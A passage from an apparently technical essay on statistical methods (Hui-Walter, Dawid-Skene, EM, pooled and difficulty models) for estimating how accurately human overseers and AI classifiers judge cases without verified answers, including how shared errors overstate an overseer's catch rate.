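| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

Roughly speaking, the school district reveals the false positives, because hardly anyone there has the disease, and the sanatorium reveals the misses. The fitted base rates are 2.7% and 71.7%. The estimated error rates, with standard errors below one percentage point, are:

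| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Miss rate | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Miss rate in 362 culture-proven patients | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The close match in the last row applies only to the misses. The 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group.

Because the base rates are so far apart, treating the Mantoux result as the truth works nearly as well as Hui and Walter's method. It gives the Tine test a false positive rate of 9/537 = 1.7% in the school district and a miss rate of 31/918 = 3.4% in the sanatorium. Hui and Walter's method is more useful when each group is a more mixed set of healthy and ill people.

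### Do error rates stay the same?

The tuberculosis data could not show whether the tests were equally sensitive in both places, because the school district had only about 15 true cases by the fitted model's estimate. There are often reasons to expect error rates to differ between groups. Walter and Irwig give the example of mammography, where error rates may change with age because breast tissue changes.

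The method needs one group of cases in which targets are rarer, which is a problem with human raters. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so raters' miss rates may differ between the groups.

A calculation shows how much harm this can do. Suppose half of the reported posts and 5% of the random ones are harmful. The AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both. The reviewer also has 95% specificity on both, but her sensitivity falls from 90% on reported posts to 70% on random ones. Applying Hui and Walter's method to the expected tables gives:

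| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's sensitivity, reported posts | 90% | 91% |
| Reviewer's sensitivity, random posts | 70% | 91% |
| AI's false positive rate | 5% | 6.1% |
| Base rate, random posts | 5% | 3.8% |

The method has interpreted many of the harmful posts she missed as false alarms by the AI. Her estimated sensitivity is therefore about right for the reported posts but 21 points too high for the random ones. The output doesn't show this error because a model with six unknowns can fit six numbers perfectly. A third group would help, since it gives nine numbers for seven unknowns, leaving two to test the fit. Choosing groups in which harmful posts look about equally common and are equally hard to spot would be safer still, but the base rates would then be too close for the method to work well.

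### Judges and juries

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel created a record much like an override log by asking American judges how they would have decided cases that a jury decided. Gastwirth and Sinclair later applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 of these trials, using burglary and car theft cases as the two groups (reported in Spencer, 2008, *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*).

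| | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convicts a defendant who is not guilty | 0.0% | 39.9 |
| Judge acquits a guilty defendant | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| Jury convicts a defendant who is not guilty | 0.9% | 8.9 |
| Jury acquits a guilty defendant | 19.2% | 4.4 |

The estimate in the first row is almost uninformative, since a standard error of 40 points allows for a judge who convicts most innocent defendants. The error is probably this large because too few defendants were innocent, and the share who were innocent was too similar for the two crimes. Spencer also doubts that error rates were constant, because cases differ in difficulty and strength of evidence.

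Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, avoided that assumption by using newer data from four US jurisdictions, where judges and jurors had also rated the strength of the evidence. These ratings in effect served as extra raters. In 271 trials, the estimated chance of convicting a defendant who was not guilty was 25% for juries, with a standard error of 7 points, and 37% for judges. The trials were not a random sample, and two of the places were chosen for their many hung juries. The figures therefore do not describe American courts in general, but they show that the earlier estimate of zero gave little assurance that such errors were rare.

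Spencer also derives a simpler result that needs neither a third rater nor a second group. If two raters are equally accurate and err independently, the formula for agreement gives each an accuracy of ½(1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)). Judges and juries agreed in 77% of the newer cases, which gives 87%. This overestimates the jury's accuracy if the judge is at least as accurate and their errors tend to coincide. Spencer finds both conditions plausible, as judge and jury hear the same evidence. An organisation whose AI is at least as accurate as its overseers can use this result in the same way. For the overseer and AI who agreed on 81.5% of posts, it gives a ceiling of about 90%, compared with the three-rater estimate of 85%.

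### More than two answers

For R raters and K categories, Walter and Irwig count (K − 1)(RK + 1) unknowns and Kᴿ − 1 free numbers in the table. The two language models that sorted code comments into seven labels gave 90 unknowns and 48 free numbers. A third model would have given 132 unknowns and 342 free numbers. More categories add unknowns, but with three raters the table grows faster, so three raters are enough by this count for any number of categories.

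Having enough numbers does not guarantee a unique solution, so later work looked for conditions that do. Under conditional independence, the table of verdicts is a sum of layers, one for each true category. With two raters the table is a matrix, which can usually be split into such layers in many ways. With three it is a *tensor*, a three-dimensional array, and the split is unique under fairly general conditions, roughly that each rater can tell the categories apart. The split still does not determine the order of the layers, which is the label switching problem again, and seven categories have 5,040 possible orders.

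The drawback is that comparing three raters at once takes more data. With seven categories, the table for three raters has 343 cells, many of them nearly empty, while the table for each pair has only 49. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses only the tables for pairs. Its simpler algorithm relies on specialists, such as a reviewer who says "spam" only when a post is spam. A colleague's answers on the posts she labels spam then show directly how the colleague treats spam. The analyst doesn't have to know who the specialists are, because the algorithm looks for the most extreme patterns of answers. The specialists can be slightly imperfect, but every category needs one.

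Ibrahim and colleagues offer a second algorithm for crowds without such reliable people, but its guarantee requires two separate groups of raters, each with near-specialists for every category. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) reduces this requirement to one group. It also shows how to fill in the table for two raters who never judged the same cases. For example, if a day shift and a night shift share no posts, two other reviewers can link them. One judges some of the day shift's posts, the other judges some of the night shift's, and the two also judge some posts in common.

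### An AI more accurate than its graders

In the first example, the AI's estimated accuracy was 95%, higher than that of either grader, so the estimate for the AI can exceed the graders' own accuracy. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, turns this into a method for small tests with several categories. The method assumes that all raters are equally accurate and that every wrong answer is equally likely. In the worked example, four raters and a system sort ten cases into four categories.

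1. Estimate the raters' accuracy from their agreement. With N categories and accuracy c, two raters agree with probability c² + (1 − c)²/(N − 1). The raters agreed in 20 of 60 pairs, which gives c = 50%.
2. Estimate how common each category is from how often the raters chose it, correcting for their errors.
3. Use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each answer is in each case. Where three raters said C and one said D, C has a probability of 86%.
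4. Compare the system with the most probable answers, allowing for the chance that those are wrong. In three cases where the top answer was about 85% probable, the system matched it twice, which implies an accuracy of 77%. Averaging over all ten cases gives 73%.

Ten cases can only illustrate the arithmetic. In Lehner's simulations with five categories and three raters who were each 60% accurate, 200 cases were enough to estimate the system's accuracy to within about 10 points, even when the system was 90% accurate.

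In simulations where raters differed in skill, cases differed in difficulty and some mistakes were more likely than others, the method tended to underrate good systems. The raters agreed more often than the formula predicted, so the method overestimated their accuracy and attributed too many disagreements to errors by the system. With raters who were 40% accurate, it estimated a 90% accurate system at around 60%. This bias is at least cautious, but the method could overrate an AI trained on the raters' own labels, because the AI may have learned their mistakes.

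Lehner warns against using the method on forecasts. A doctor making a diagnosis examines signs that the disease has produced, but one making a prognosis can only weigh factors that may lead to the outcome. Two forecasters may agree because they weigh the same factors, regardless of the outcome. The warning applies equally to the other methods in this section, and it rules out using any of them on the bail judges, who were predicting whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested.

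### Choosing the third rater

The best third rater is accurate and has little in common with either the overseer or the AI, but in practice most candidates resemble one of them. If the third rater shares errors with the overseer, the two agree more often, and the formula for three raters then gives a higher estimate of the overseer's accuracy and a lower estimate of the AI's. Sharing errors with the AI has the opposite effect.

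Adding a second human reviewer is likely to make the overseer seem more reliable than she is, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes. Walter and Irwig expected clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients, and the same can be expected of reviewers who learned one content policy from one trainer. Someone from another team or with a different professional background would be a better choice, if she is accurate enough.

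Another AI model is cheap and can judge every case, but using it as the third rater will tend to make the AI look more accurate than it is. Corrada-Emmanuel got nearly independent networks by training them on separate records and giving each only three of the thirteen available features, chosen after trying about 100 ways of dividing the features. As a result, the networks were only about 65% accurate. Large language models trained on much the same text have no such separation. An organisation that can afford both a human and a model as third rater should compute the overseer's accuracy with each. If people mainly share errors with people and models with models, the overseer's true accuracy lies between the two results.

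An earlier version of the same AI is the worst candidate for a third rater. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* sets out a "Rule of Three", under which three readings of each case by a single test can be enough to estimate its accuracy. But repeated readings help only if their errors are independent, and a new version of an AI often repeats the old one's errors. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate, and its predecessor was 90% accurate and made all of the same errors plus others. With an independent overseer who is 85% accurate, the formula would estimate the AI's accuracy at just over 100% and the overseer's at 81%.

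A later outcome, such as a successful appeal or a confirmed fraud, is usually the most independent third rater, because it draws on evidence that neither the overseer nor the AI had. It can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, since the method estimates its error rates along with those of the other raters. But the overseer's decision often affects the outcome. Nobody complains about a post that a reviewer has already removed, and only users whose posts were removed can appeal. An outcome works as a third rater only where it would have been the same whatever the overseer decided.

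## Fitting the Dawid-Skene model and its successors

The formulas for three raters require all three to judge every case, but few oversight logs are that complete. A platform may have forty reviewers, each with a separate queue, and only a handful of posts that two of them saw. Dawid and Skene's procedure works despite such gaps because it searches for the base rate and error rates that make the whole log most probable, rather than solving equations for one complete table.

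### The likelihood and the EM algorithm

The *likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the verdicts in the log. As with two raters, each post's probability has a harmful term and a harmless term. If the overseer and the AI flag a post and a second reviewer clears it, the probability is

p × Se(overseer) × Se(AI) × (1 − Se(second)) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(overseer)) × (1 − Sp(AI)) × Sp(second)

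Multiplying these probabilities across all posts gives the likelihood of the log. If a rater did not judge a post, the method leaves that rater's factor out of the post's terms.

With the true answers in hand, an analyst could find the error rates by counting. With the error rates in hand, she could find each post's probability of being harmful by Bayes' rule. She has neither, so the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

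1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct and compute the base rate and each rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use those figures to compute the probability that each post is harmful.
4. Recompute the base rate and confusion matrices, counting a post with a 60% probability as 0.6 of a harmful post and 0.4 of a harmless one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

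No round can lower the likelihood. The table below shows the procedure on 1,000 posts. Its counts match a base rate of 20%, with sensitivity and specificity of 80% and 90% for the overseer, 90% and 95% for the AI, and 70% and 90% for the second reviewer. The last two columns give the probability that a post with that row's pattern is harmful.

| Flagged by | Posts | First round | At convergence |
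|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 101 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Overseer and AI | 47 | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Overseer and second reviewer | 19 | 66.9% | 60.4% |
| AI and second reviewer | 29 | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| Overseer only | 73 | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| AI only | 43 | 15.0% | 25.6% |
| Second reviewer only | 71 | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Nobody | 617 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The majority vote labels 101 + 47 + 19 + 29 = 196 posts harmful. The overseer flagged 167 of them, so her starting sensitivity is 85.2%. She cleared 731 of the other 804, a specificity of 90.9%.

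For a post that only the AI flagged, the harmful term is 0.196 × 0.148 × 0.903 × 0.240 = 0.0063 and the harmless term is 0.804 × 0.909 × 0.0535 × 0.912 = 0.0356, so the probability of harm is 0.0063/(0.0063 + 0.0356) = 15%.

Adding up the probabilities over all 1,000 posts gives 194.6 expected harmful posts. The overseer flagged 101 × 0.997 + 47 × 0.910 + 19 × 0.669 + 73 × 0.058 = 160.4 of them, so her sensitivity falls to 82.4%. After about 15 rounds, every estimate is within 0.1 points of its final value.

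| | Majority vote | After one round | At convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 19.6% | 19.5% | 20.1% |
| Overseer's sensitivity | 85.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| AI's sensitivity | 90.3% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| Second reviewer's sensitivity | 76.0% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Overseer's specificity | 90.9% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| AI's specificity | 94.7% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| Second reviewer's specificity | 91.2% | 90.1% | 90.0% |

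The small remaining gaps come from rounding the counts to whole posts. A real sample would add chance variation. With 1,000 posts, the standard error of the overseer's estimated sensitivity is about 4.0 points, compared with 2.8 if a panel had adjudicated every post.

These estimates imply that if the overseer overrode the AI whenever they disagreed, she would catch about 87% of its errors and overturn about 12% of its correct verdicts. Both figures depend on conditional independence.

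A majority vote treats a lone flag from the AI and a lone flag from the overseer alike, but the fitted model gives them a 26% and a 7% chance of being correct. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) show in *Learning From Crowds* that this difference comes from the fixed weight each rater's verdict has on the log-odds scale. The weight is ln(Se/(1 − Se)) + ln(Sp/(1 − Sp)), which is 3.6 for the overseer, 5.1 for the AI and 3.0 for the second reviewer.

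Researchers with data in this layout often go no further than a majority vote, despite its bias. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) had two people and a language model label the skills mentioned in job advertisements, and used the majority label as the ground truth.

### Many overseers, few shared cases

Software will fit the model to a log in which the AI judges every post and each post goes to one overseer, but the estimates mean little. Suppose that the overseers are assigned posts at random and don't see the AI's judgments. Each overseer adds two unknowns, her sensitivity and specificity, and the log supplies two free numbers about her, how often she flags posts that the AI flagged and how often she flags posts that it cleared. The AI's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate are three more unknowns, but the log supplies only one more free number, the AI's flag rate. The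 log therefore has two fewer free numbers than the model has unknowns, however many overseers it covers, so it can't determine them all.

Posts that two overseers both judged can supply the missing information. Their verdicts and the AI's form a three-rater table, which yields the base rate and the AI's error rates. Those rates then make it possible to estimate every other overseer's reliability by comparing their verdicts with the AI's, even if they never judged the same post as a colleague.

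For example, suppose we estimate from the shared posts that 20% of posts are harmful and that the AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Then 82% of the posts the AI flags are harmful, as are 2.6% of those it clears. If another overseer flags 67.3% of the posts the AI flags and 11.8% of those it clears, we can solve two linear equations to estimate her sensitivity at 80% and her specificity at 90%.

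The shared posts have to be a random sample for this to work. Many organisations ask for a second opinion only on disputed or difficult posts, and the AI's error rates on those would misrepresent its error rates on the rest.

### Pooling information across overseers

If a new overseer has seen only five harmful posts and caught two, the plain model estimates her sensitivity at near 40%, but that estimate is mostly noise. A *hierarchical* model assumes that the overseers' error rates come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution's centre and spread along with the model's other unknowns. This pulls the estimates for overseers with little data towards the centre.

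Suppose the team's sensitivities average 80%, and their spread gives that average the weight of 20 cases. The new overseer, who caught 2 of 5 harmful posts, gets an estimate of (16 + 2)/(20 + 5) = 72%. A colleague who caught 80 of 200 gets (16 + 80)/(20 + 200) = 44%, because her 200 cases outweigh the 20 from the team average.

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four crowdsourced language datasets with reference answers. The results below are for two of them. In the first, 164 people judged whether one sentence follows from another (800 items). In the second, 294 players of the online game Phrase Detectives labelled what phrases refer to (5,892 items).

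| | Sentence pairs | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| Correct labels, Dawid-Skene | 92% | 94% |
| Correct labels, hierarchical | 93% | 89% |
| Correlation with raters' true accuracy, majority vote | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with raters' true accuracy, Dawid-Skene | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with raters' true accuracy, hierarchical | 0.90 | 0.76 |

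Pooling improved the results slightly on the sentence pairs but made them worse on the game. Paun and colleagues attribute the worse results to the mix of players, because a few excellent players produced most of the labels and many weak ones produced the rest. A single bell-shaped distribution pulls the estimates for both groups towards a middle value that describes neither. A review team that mixes careful people with people who click through without checking would cause the same problem, which should be visible in a histogram of the unpooled estimates. Paun and colleagues suggest using a distribution with more than one peak for such crowds.

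The correlations also make all of these methods look better as tools for oversight than they are, because a model that overrated every rater by ten points would still have a correlation of 1.

The game did show why a full confusion matrix is worth estimating. Seven players had admitted to spamming, but half of them were right at least 55% of the time, so their overall accuracy looked only mediocre. One typical spammer gave nearly every phrase the most common label, which was clear from the confusion matrix because its rows were nearly identical. Similarly, an overseer who clears everything would have a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

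Estimating fewer numbers per rater is another remedy for sparse data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared methods for combining the scores of five AI judges, using human ratings as the reference. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 25 cells, and 50 cases are too few to fill them. Ahn's alternative puts every case on a single scale of quality and gives each judge one number for how closely its scores follow that scale, plus the cut-off points between scores. The figures below are rank correlations with the human ratings of news summaries.

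| | 1,600 summaries | 50 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| Ahn's model | 0.556 | 0.550 |

With 50 cases, the Dawid-Skene model lost nearly all its advantage over the plain average, and on a set of machine translations it did slightly worse than the average. The reduction in free parameters is smaller for a yes-or-no verdict, because a two-by-two matrix has only two to begin with.

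### Allowing for difficult cases

The Dawid-Skene model gives an overseer the same chance of error on every harmful post, however obvious or obscure. That is unfair to a senior reviewer who receives the hardest posts. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds a number for each case. As Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, set it out, the probability that a rater with skill α is right about a case with easiness β is

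1/(1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 95% of the time on an easy case (β = 1.5) and 60% of the time on a hard one (β = 0.2). A rater with a skill of 1 is right 82% and 55% of the time, so the two are almost equally accurate on hard cases.

In exchange, the model describes raters more crudely. It gives each rater a single skill number, which can't distinguish misses from false alarms, and it assumes that all raters find the same cases hard. That assumption fails when an overseer speaks the dialect of a post, because the post is then easier for them than for raters who don't.

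Estimating a difficulty for each case also requires many verdicts per case. Paun and colleagues could not fit their own difficulty models to the Phrase Detectives data, which were too sparse even with about seven labels per item. They could fit one that also allowed for raters' skill to the sentence pairs, but it reached 93%, no better than the hierarchical model without difficulty. An override log has two verdicts per case, so most organisations cannot estimate difficulty for each case. It is more realistic to sort posts into a few types, such as by language or policy area, and estimate error rates for each type.

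### Using the content of the cases

A log usually points to the post, which contains evidence that the verdicts do not. Raykar and colleagues replace the single base rate p with a separate probability for each case, which a logistic regression computes from the case's features. They fit the regression and the error rates together using EM. Each round trains the regression on the current probabilities, then uses its predictions to update them.

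They tested this with simulated radiologists on 2,115 mammogram regions that biopsies had shown to be cancerous or benign. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method ranks a random cancer above a random benign region.

| | Majority vote | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, three novices | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| One expert, seven novices | 0.872 | 0.967 |
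| Four real radiologists, 75 breast MRI lesions | 0.937 | 0.944 |

The simulated radiologists made errors independently and at constant rates, as the model assumes. With real radiologists, the gain shrank to less than a point, though 75 lesions are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

CROWDLAB, a method by Goh and colleagues at the data-quality company Cleanlab, is simpler and works with any classifier. It takes a weighted average of the classifier's predicted probabilities and the raters' labels. A rater's weight depends on how often she agrees with others, compared with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. If that baseline is 60% accurate and she agrees with others 90% of the time, her weight is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

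Their main test used 10,000 small photographs labelled by 511 people, who were chosen to include the least accurate in the pool. Each method selected the 100 majority-vote labels it rated least likely to be correct. Its score is the number of errors among those labels divided by the number expected among 100 labels picked at random.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene, people only | 13.3 | 14.6 |
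| Dawid-Skene with the classifier as an extra rater | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| CROWDLAB | 17.8 | 20.9 |

The middle row, which matters most for oversight, shows that adding a classifier as one more rater made the Dawid-Skene model worse at finding errors, even though the stronger classifier was 94% accurate and the average person 91%. A likely reason is that Goh and colleagues had trained both classifiers on the majority votes of the same people, so the classifier tended to repeat the crowd's mistakes and the model treated the resulting agreement as confirmation. An AI trained on a platform's past moderation decisions has likewise learned from the judgments of its overseers.

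Content helped less when labels were plentiful. With about 50 labels per photograph, simple agreement scored 43 to 44 and CROWDLAB 44 to 49. CROWDLAB also gives each person a single score suited to ranking, so it does not supply the sensitivity and specificity needed to compute a catch rate.

### One expert per case

In many workplaces no two experts ever judge the same case. A patient sees one doctor, and one auditor examines a tax return. If there is no AI verdict either, the log contains no agreement to analyse. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky (2021), in *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?*, developed a way to rank experts from such logs by manufacturing the missing second opinions:

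1. Train a separate model on each expert's past decisions, so that it predicts what she would decide from the features of a case.
2. For each case that expert A decided, let the models of all the other experts vote.
3. Weight each vote by the model's confidence.
4. Score A by the confidence-weighted share of her decisions that match the vote.

A score of 0.8 does not mean that A is right 80% of the time, because the models are imperfect and even a flawless expert would sometimes disagree with them. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) uses a small number of verified labels to convert scores into accuracies. The method pools the verified cases of all experts and creates artificial experts by randomly flipping a known share of the correct answers. Each artificial expert has a known accuracy and a computable score,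 and a line through these points converts the real experts' scores into estimated accuracies. The method then compares the likely error of this estimate with that of each expert's accuracy on her own verified cases, and uses the better estimate or a blend of the two.

The next table gives the average error in the estimated accuracies, in percentage points. The first three rows use 20 simulated experts who are right 61% to 80% of the time. The last two use 40 people whom Dong and colleagues paid to judge whether product reviews were positive. Each person judged 200 reviews.

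| | Verified decisions per expert | Dong and colleagues' method | Counting verified decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audits | 5 | 4.1 | 14.2 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 2.3 | 13.2 |
| Spam | 5 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| Product reviews, real people | 5 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Product reviews, real people | 50 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Counting does badly with five cases because it can only return multiples of 20%. The large gains come from simulated experts, whose errors Dong and colleagues also generated by flipping labels at random. The gain was smaller with real people. With five verified labels per person, a much simpler method, which compares each person with one classifier trained on all the verified labels, came within 0.2 points. Dong and colleagues point out that 200 decisions per person are few for training a model. Real mistakes are also less random than simulated ones, which would hurt the method however many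 decisions each person made.

Random mistakes largely cancel out when several models vote, but shared habits remain. The score therefore measures how closely an expert follows her colleagues' habits, and it ranks experts by accuracy only if those habits are mostly right. For example, 10% of the posts on a platform might be harmful messages in coded slang, which nearly all reviewers clear. We assume that the models have learned this habit perfectly, and we ignore the confidence weights.

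| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Right on 95% of posts of every kind | Follows the common habit on 95% of posts |
| Agreement with the models | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% |

The ranking puts Y above X, although X is right on 95% of posts and Y on only 86%. Verified labels correct the estimate for X but not for Y. An artificial expert with accuracy q agrees with the models on 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of posts, so X's 86% agreement translates correctly into 95% accuracy. Y's 95% agreement translates into 106%, which the method would cut to 100%. The translation fails for Y because it assumes that experts err at random.

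Dong and colleagues did test their method with correlated errors, in which every expert was 20 points more likely to err on one group of cases, and it still matched or beat the alternatives. But that group was only about a tenth of the cases, and the experts' accuracy on it was still 41% to 60%. Most of them were therefore close to guessing there, whereas the reviewers in the slang example are reliably wrong.

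De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) reach the same limit with a different method in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They trained a model to predict which calls to a child-maltreatment hotline the staff would refer for investigation, then measured whether each prediction rested on the decisions of many workers or only a few. This detects consistency among workers who never handled the same call, even when calls are not assigned at random. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that consistent experts may share a false belief or a bias, and that researchers cannot rule this out from the log of decisions alone.

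### Signs of a bad fit

A fitting program nearly always returns numbers, so the analyst has to check for signs that they are worthless. The simplest check is to run EM from many different starting points, as Raykar and colleagues recommend, because EM climbs to the nearest peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. If two runs end with different likelihoods, the one with the lower likelihood reached a minor peak and the analyst can discard it. If they end with the same likelihood but different error rates, the error rates are not identifiable. The mirror-image solution is the harmless case of this, and Paun and colleagues resolved it with about five reference answers per class.

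An estimate of exactly 0% or 100% is another warning sign. An overseer who flagged all three harmful posts she saw gets a sensitivity of 100%. The model then gives any post she clears zero probability of being harmful, even if ten colleagues flagged it, and EM can never move her estimate away from 100%. Raykar and colleagues avoid this by putting a prior on each error rate. Adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, for example, turns 3/3 into 4/5, or 80%. When an overseer with hundreds of cases gets 100%, the cause isn't thin data. The raters may agree more than conditional independence allows, which pushes the best-fitting value above 100%.

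When harmful posts are rare, the overseer's sensitivity is hard to estimate even from a large log. If the base rate in the three-rater worked example falls from 20% to 1%, the standard error of her sensitivity with 1,000 posts rises from 4 points to 35. With 10,000 posts it is still 11 points, whereas adjudicating them all would reduce it to 4. At the 1% base rate, only about 7% of the posts she flags are harmful, and fitting the model requires separating these from the false alarms.

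A strong prior can also largely determine a reliability estimate. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, used the Dawid-Skene model to combine crowd labels with those of in-house experts, and gave each expert a prior worth 50 correct answers. Such a prior is defensible when the aim is good labels, but not when the aim is to assess the experts, because someone who caught only 12 of 20 positives would get an estimated sensitivity of (50 + 12)/(50 + 20) = 89%. Refitting with the prior's weight halved and doubled shows how much of an estimate comes from the data. *VGGSounder* also fixed the true answers of its verified clips during fitting, which is a simple and useful way to bring verified labels into EM.

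Methods in this family can infer little when people barely agree with each other. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator by comparing agreement in panels that include the model with agreement among people alone. The paper advises against using the test when the human agreement score is below 0.2, because a model whose labels carry no information can then pass.

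A fit can pass all these checks and still be too sure of itself. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared the probabilities from several models with reference answers in 39 sets of human labels, and found the Dawid-Skene model overconfident and vote shares underconfident. They also had eleven language models label the 800 sentence pairs that people had labelled. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was:

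| | Human raters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 6.8 points | 8.9 points |
| Vote shares | 16.9 points | 1.5 points |

For the language models, counting votes gave much better calibrated probabilities than the fitted Dawid-Skene model did. Shared errors would explain this, because Dawid-Skene treats eleven matching verdicts as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

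## Measuring how often overseer and AI make the same mistakes

Shared errors distort the model's estimates of accuracy as well as its confidence. An organisation can measure how common these errors are only where it has verified labels, but several research teams have compared people and AI systems on cases with known answers.

Shared errors inflate the accuracy estimates. Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 posts, and all three misjudge the same 100 deceptive posts. Each also misjudges 100 of the other 900, independently of the others, so each is 80% accurate. Any two of them agree on all 100 deceptive posts and on about 722 of the rest, so their agreement rate is 82.2%. The three-rater formula then gives an edge of √(2 × 0.822 − 1) = 0.80, or an accuracy of 90%. That is the accuracy each reviewer would have if her verdicts on the 100 deceptive posts had been right. The inflation can't be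 corrected from the log, because it contains the same entries whether all three reviewers clear a post rightly or wrongly.

When only some of the raters share errors, the formula overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of the others. Suppose an overseer, an AI and a second reviewer are each 80% accurate. The overseer and the AI are both wrong on 10% of posts, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent, while the second reviewer's errors are unrelated to theirs. The formula estimates accuracy at 89% for the overseer and the AI and 73% for the second reviewer. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* reports the same pattern for medical tests, where the model understates the error rates of dependent observers and overstates those of independent observers in the same group.

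### Measures of shared error

The simplest measure is the *both-wrong rate*, the share of cases that both raters get wrong. It means little unless compared with the rate expected by chance, which is the product of the two error rates. In the last example, the overseer and the AI are both wrong in 10% of cases, and the rate expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the excess is 6 percentage points.

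The *correlation of correctness*, written φ (phi), puts the excess on a standard scale. If a and b are the raters' accuracies,

φ = (both-wrong rate − (1 − a)(1 − b)) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here φ = 0.06/0.16 = 0.375. It is 0 for independent raters and 1 for raters who are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, so it can reach 1 only if the two are equally accurate. An overseer who is 80% accurate and repeats every error of a 95% accurate AI has a φ of only 0.46, so the catch rate can be zero even when φ is moderate.

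A third measure, *error consistency*, starts from the share of cases on which the raters are both right or both wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

For the overseer and the AI, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375, the same as φ because the two are equally accurate. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even when one rater chose B and the other C. Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA, a version that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA and error consistency are identical.

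### From φ to the size of the bias

If three raters have the same accuracy and every pair has the same φ, the size of the bias follows from the definitions. When each rater's true edge is e, the formula gives an edge of √(e² + φ(1 − e²)). If the overseer overrides the AI whenever they disagree, her true catch rate is her true accuracy multiplied by (1 − φ), but the formula's estimate of her catch rate is the same as its estimate of her accuracy.

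| True accuracy | Estimate at φ = 0.1 | True catch rate at φ = 0.1 | Estimate at φ = 0.4 | True catch rate at φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 71% | 59% | 84% | 39% |
| 80% | 83% | 72% | 89% | 48% |
| 95% | 96% | 86% | 97% | 57% |

When raters are accurate, an accuracy estimate can be nearly right and still greatly overstate how many of the AI's errors the overseer would catch. At 95% accuracy and a φ of 0.4, the estimate is two points too high, but it implies that the overseer would catch 97% of the AI's errors, when she would catch 57%. An organisation that checks only whether its accuracy estimates are about right would miss this overstatement.

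Medical statisticians disagree less than they seem to about whether the bias matters. Torrance-Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, found it is often relatively small, and *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports the same when the hidden factor that links two tests has a moderate effect. Both studies cover sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, but not how often one test is right when another is wrong, which is the quantity the bias distorts most.

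Torrance-Rynard also found more serious bias when the disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms, as in population screening. Content moderation is similar. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are harmful, and each of three raters independently flags 90% of them. Another 392 posts are news reports that quote threats, and all three raters wrongly flag every one. Each rater also flags 6.25% of the remaining harmless posts, independently. Pepe and Janes's formulas then give:

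| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 97% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94% |

The model has grouped the news reports with the harmful posts, so about two thirds of its "harmful" class is harmless. This makes the estimated base rate nearly three times too high.

### When the model understates error

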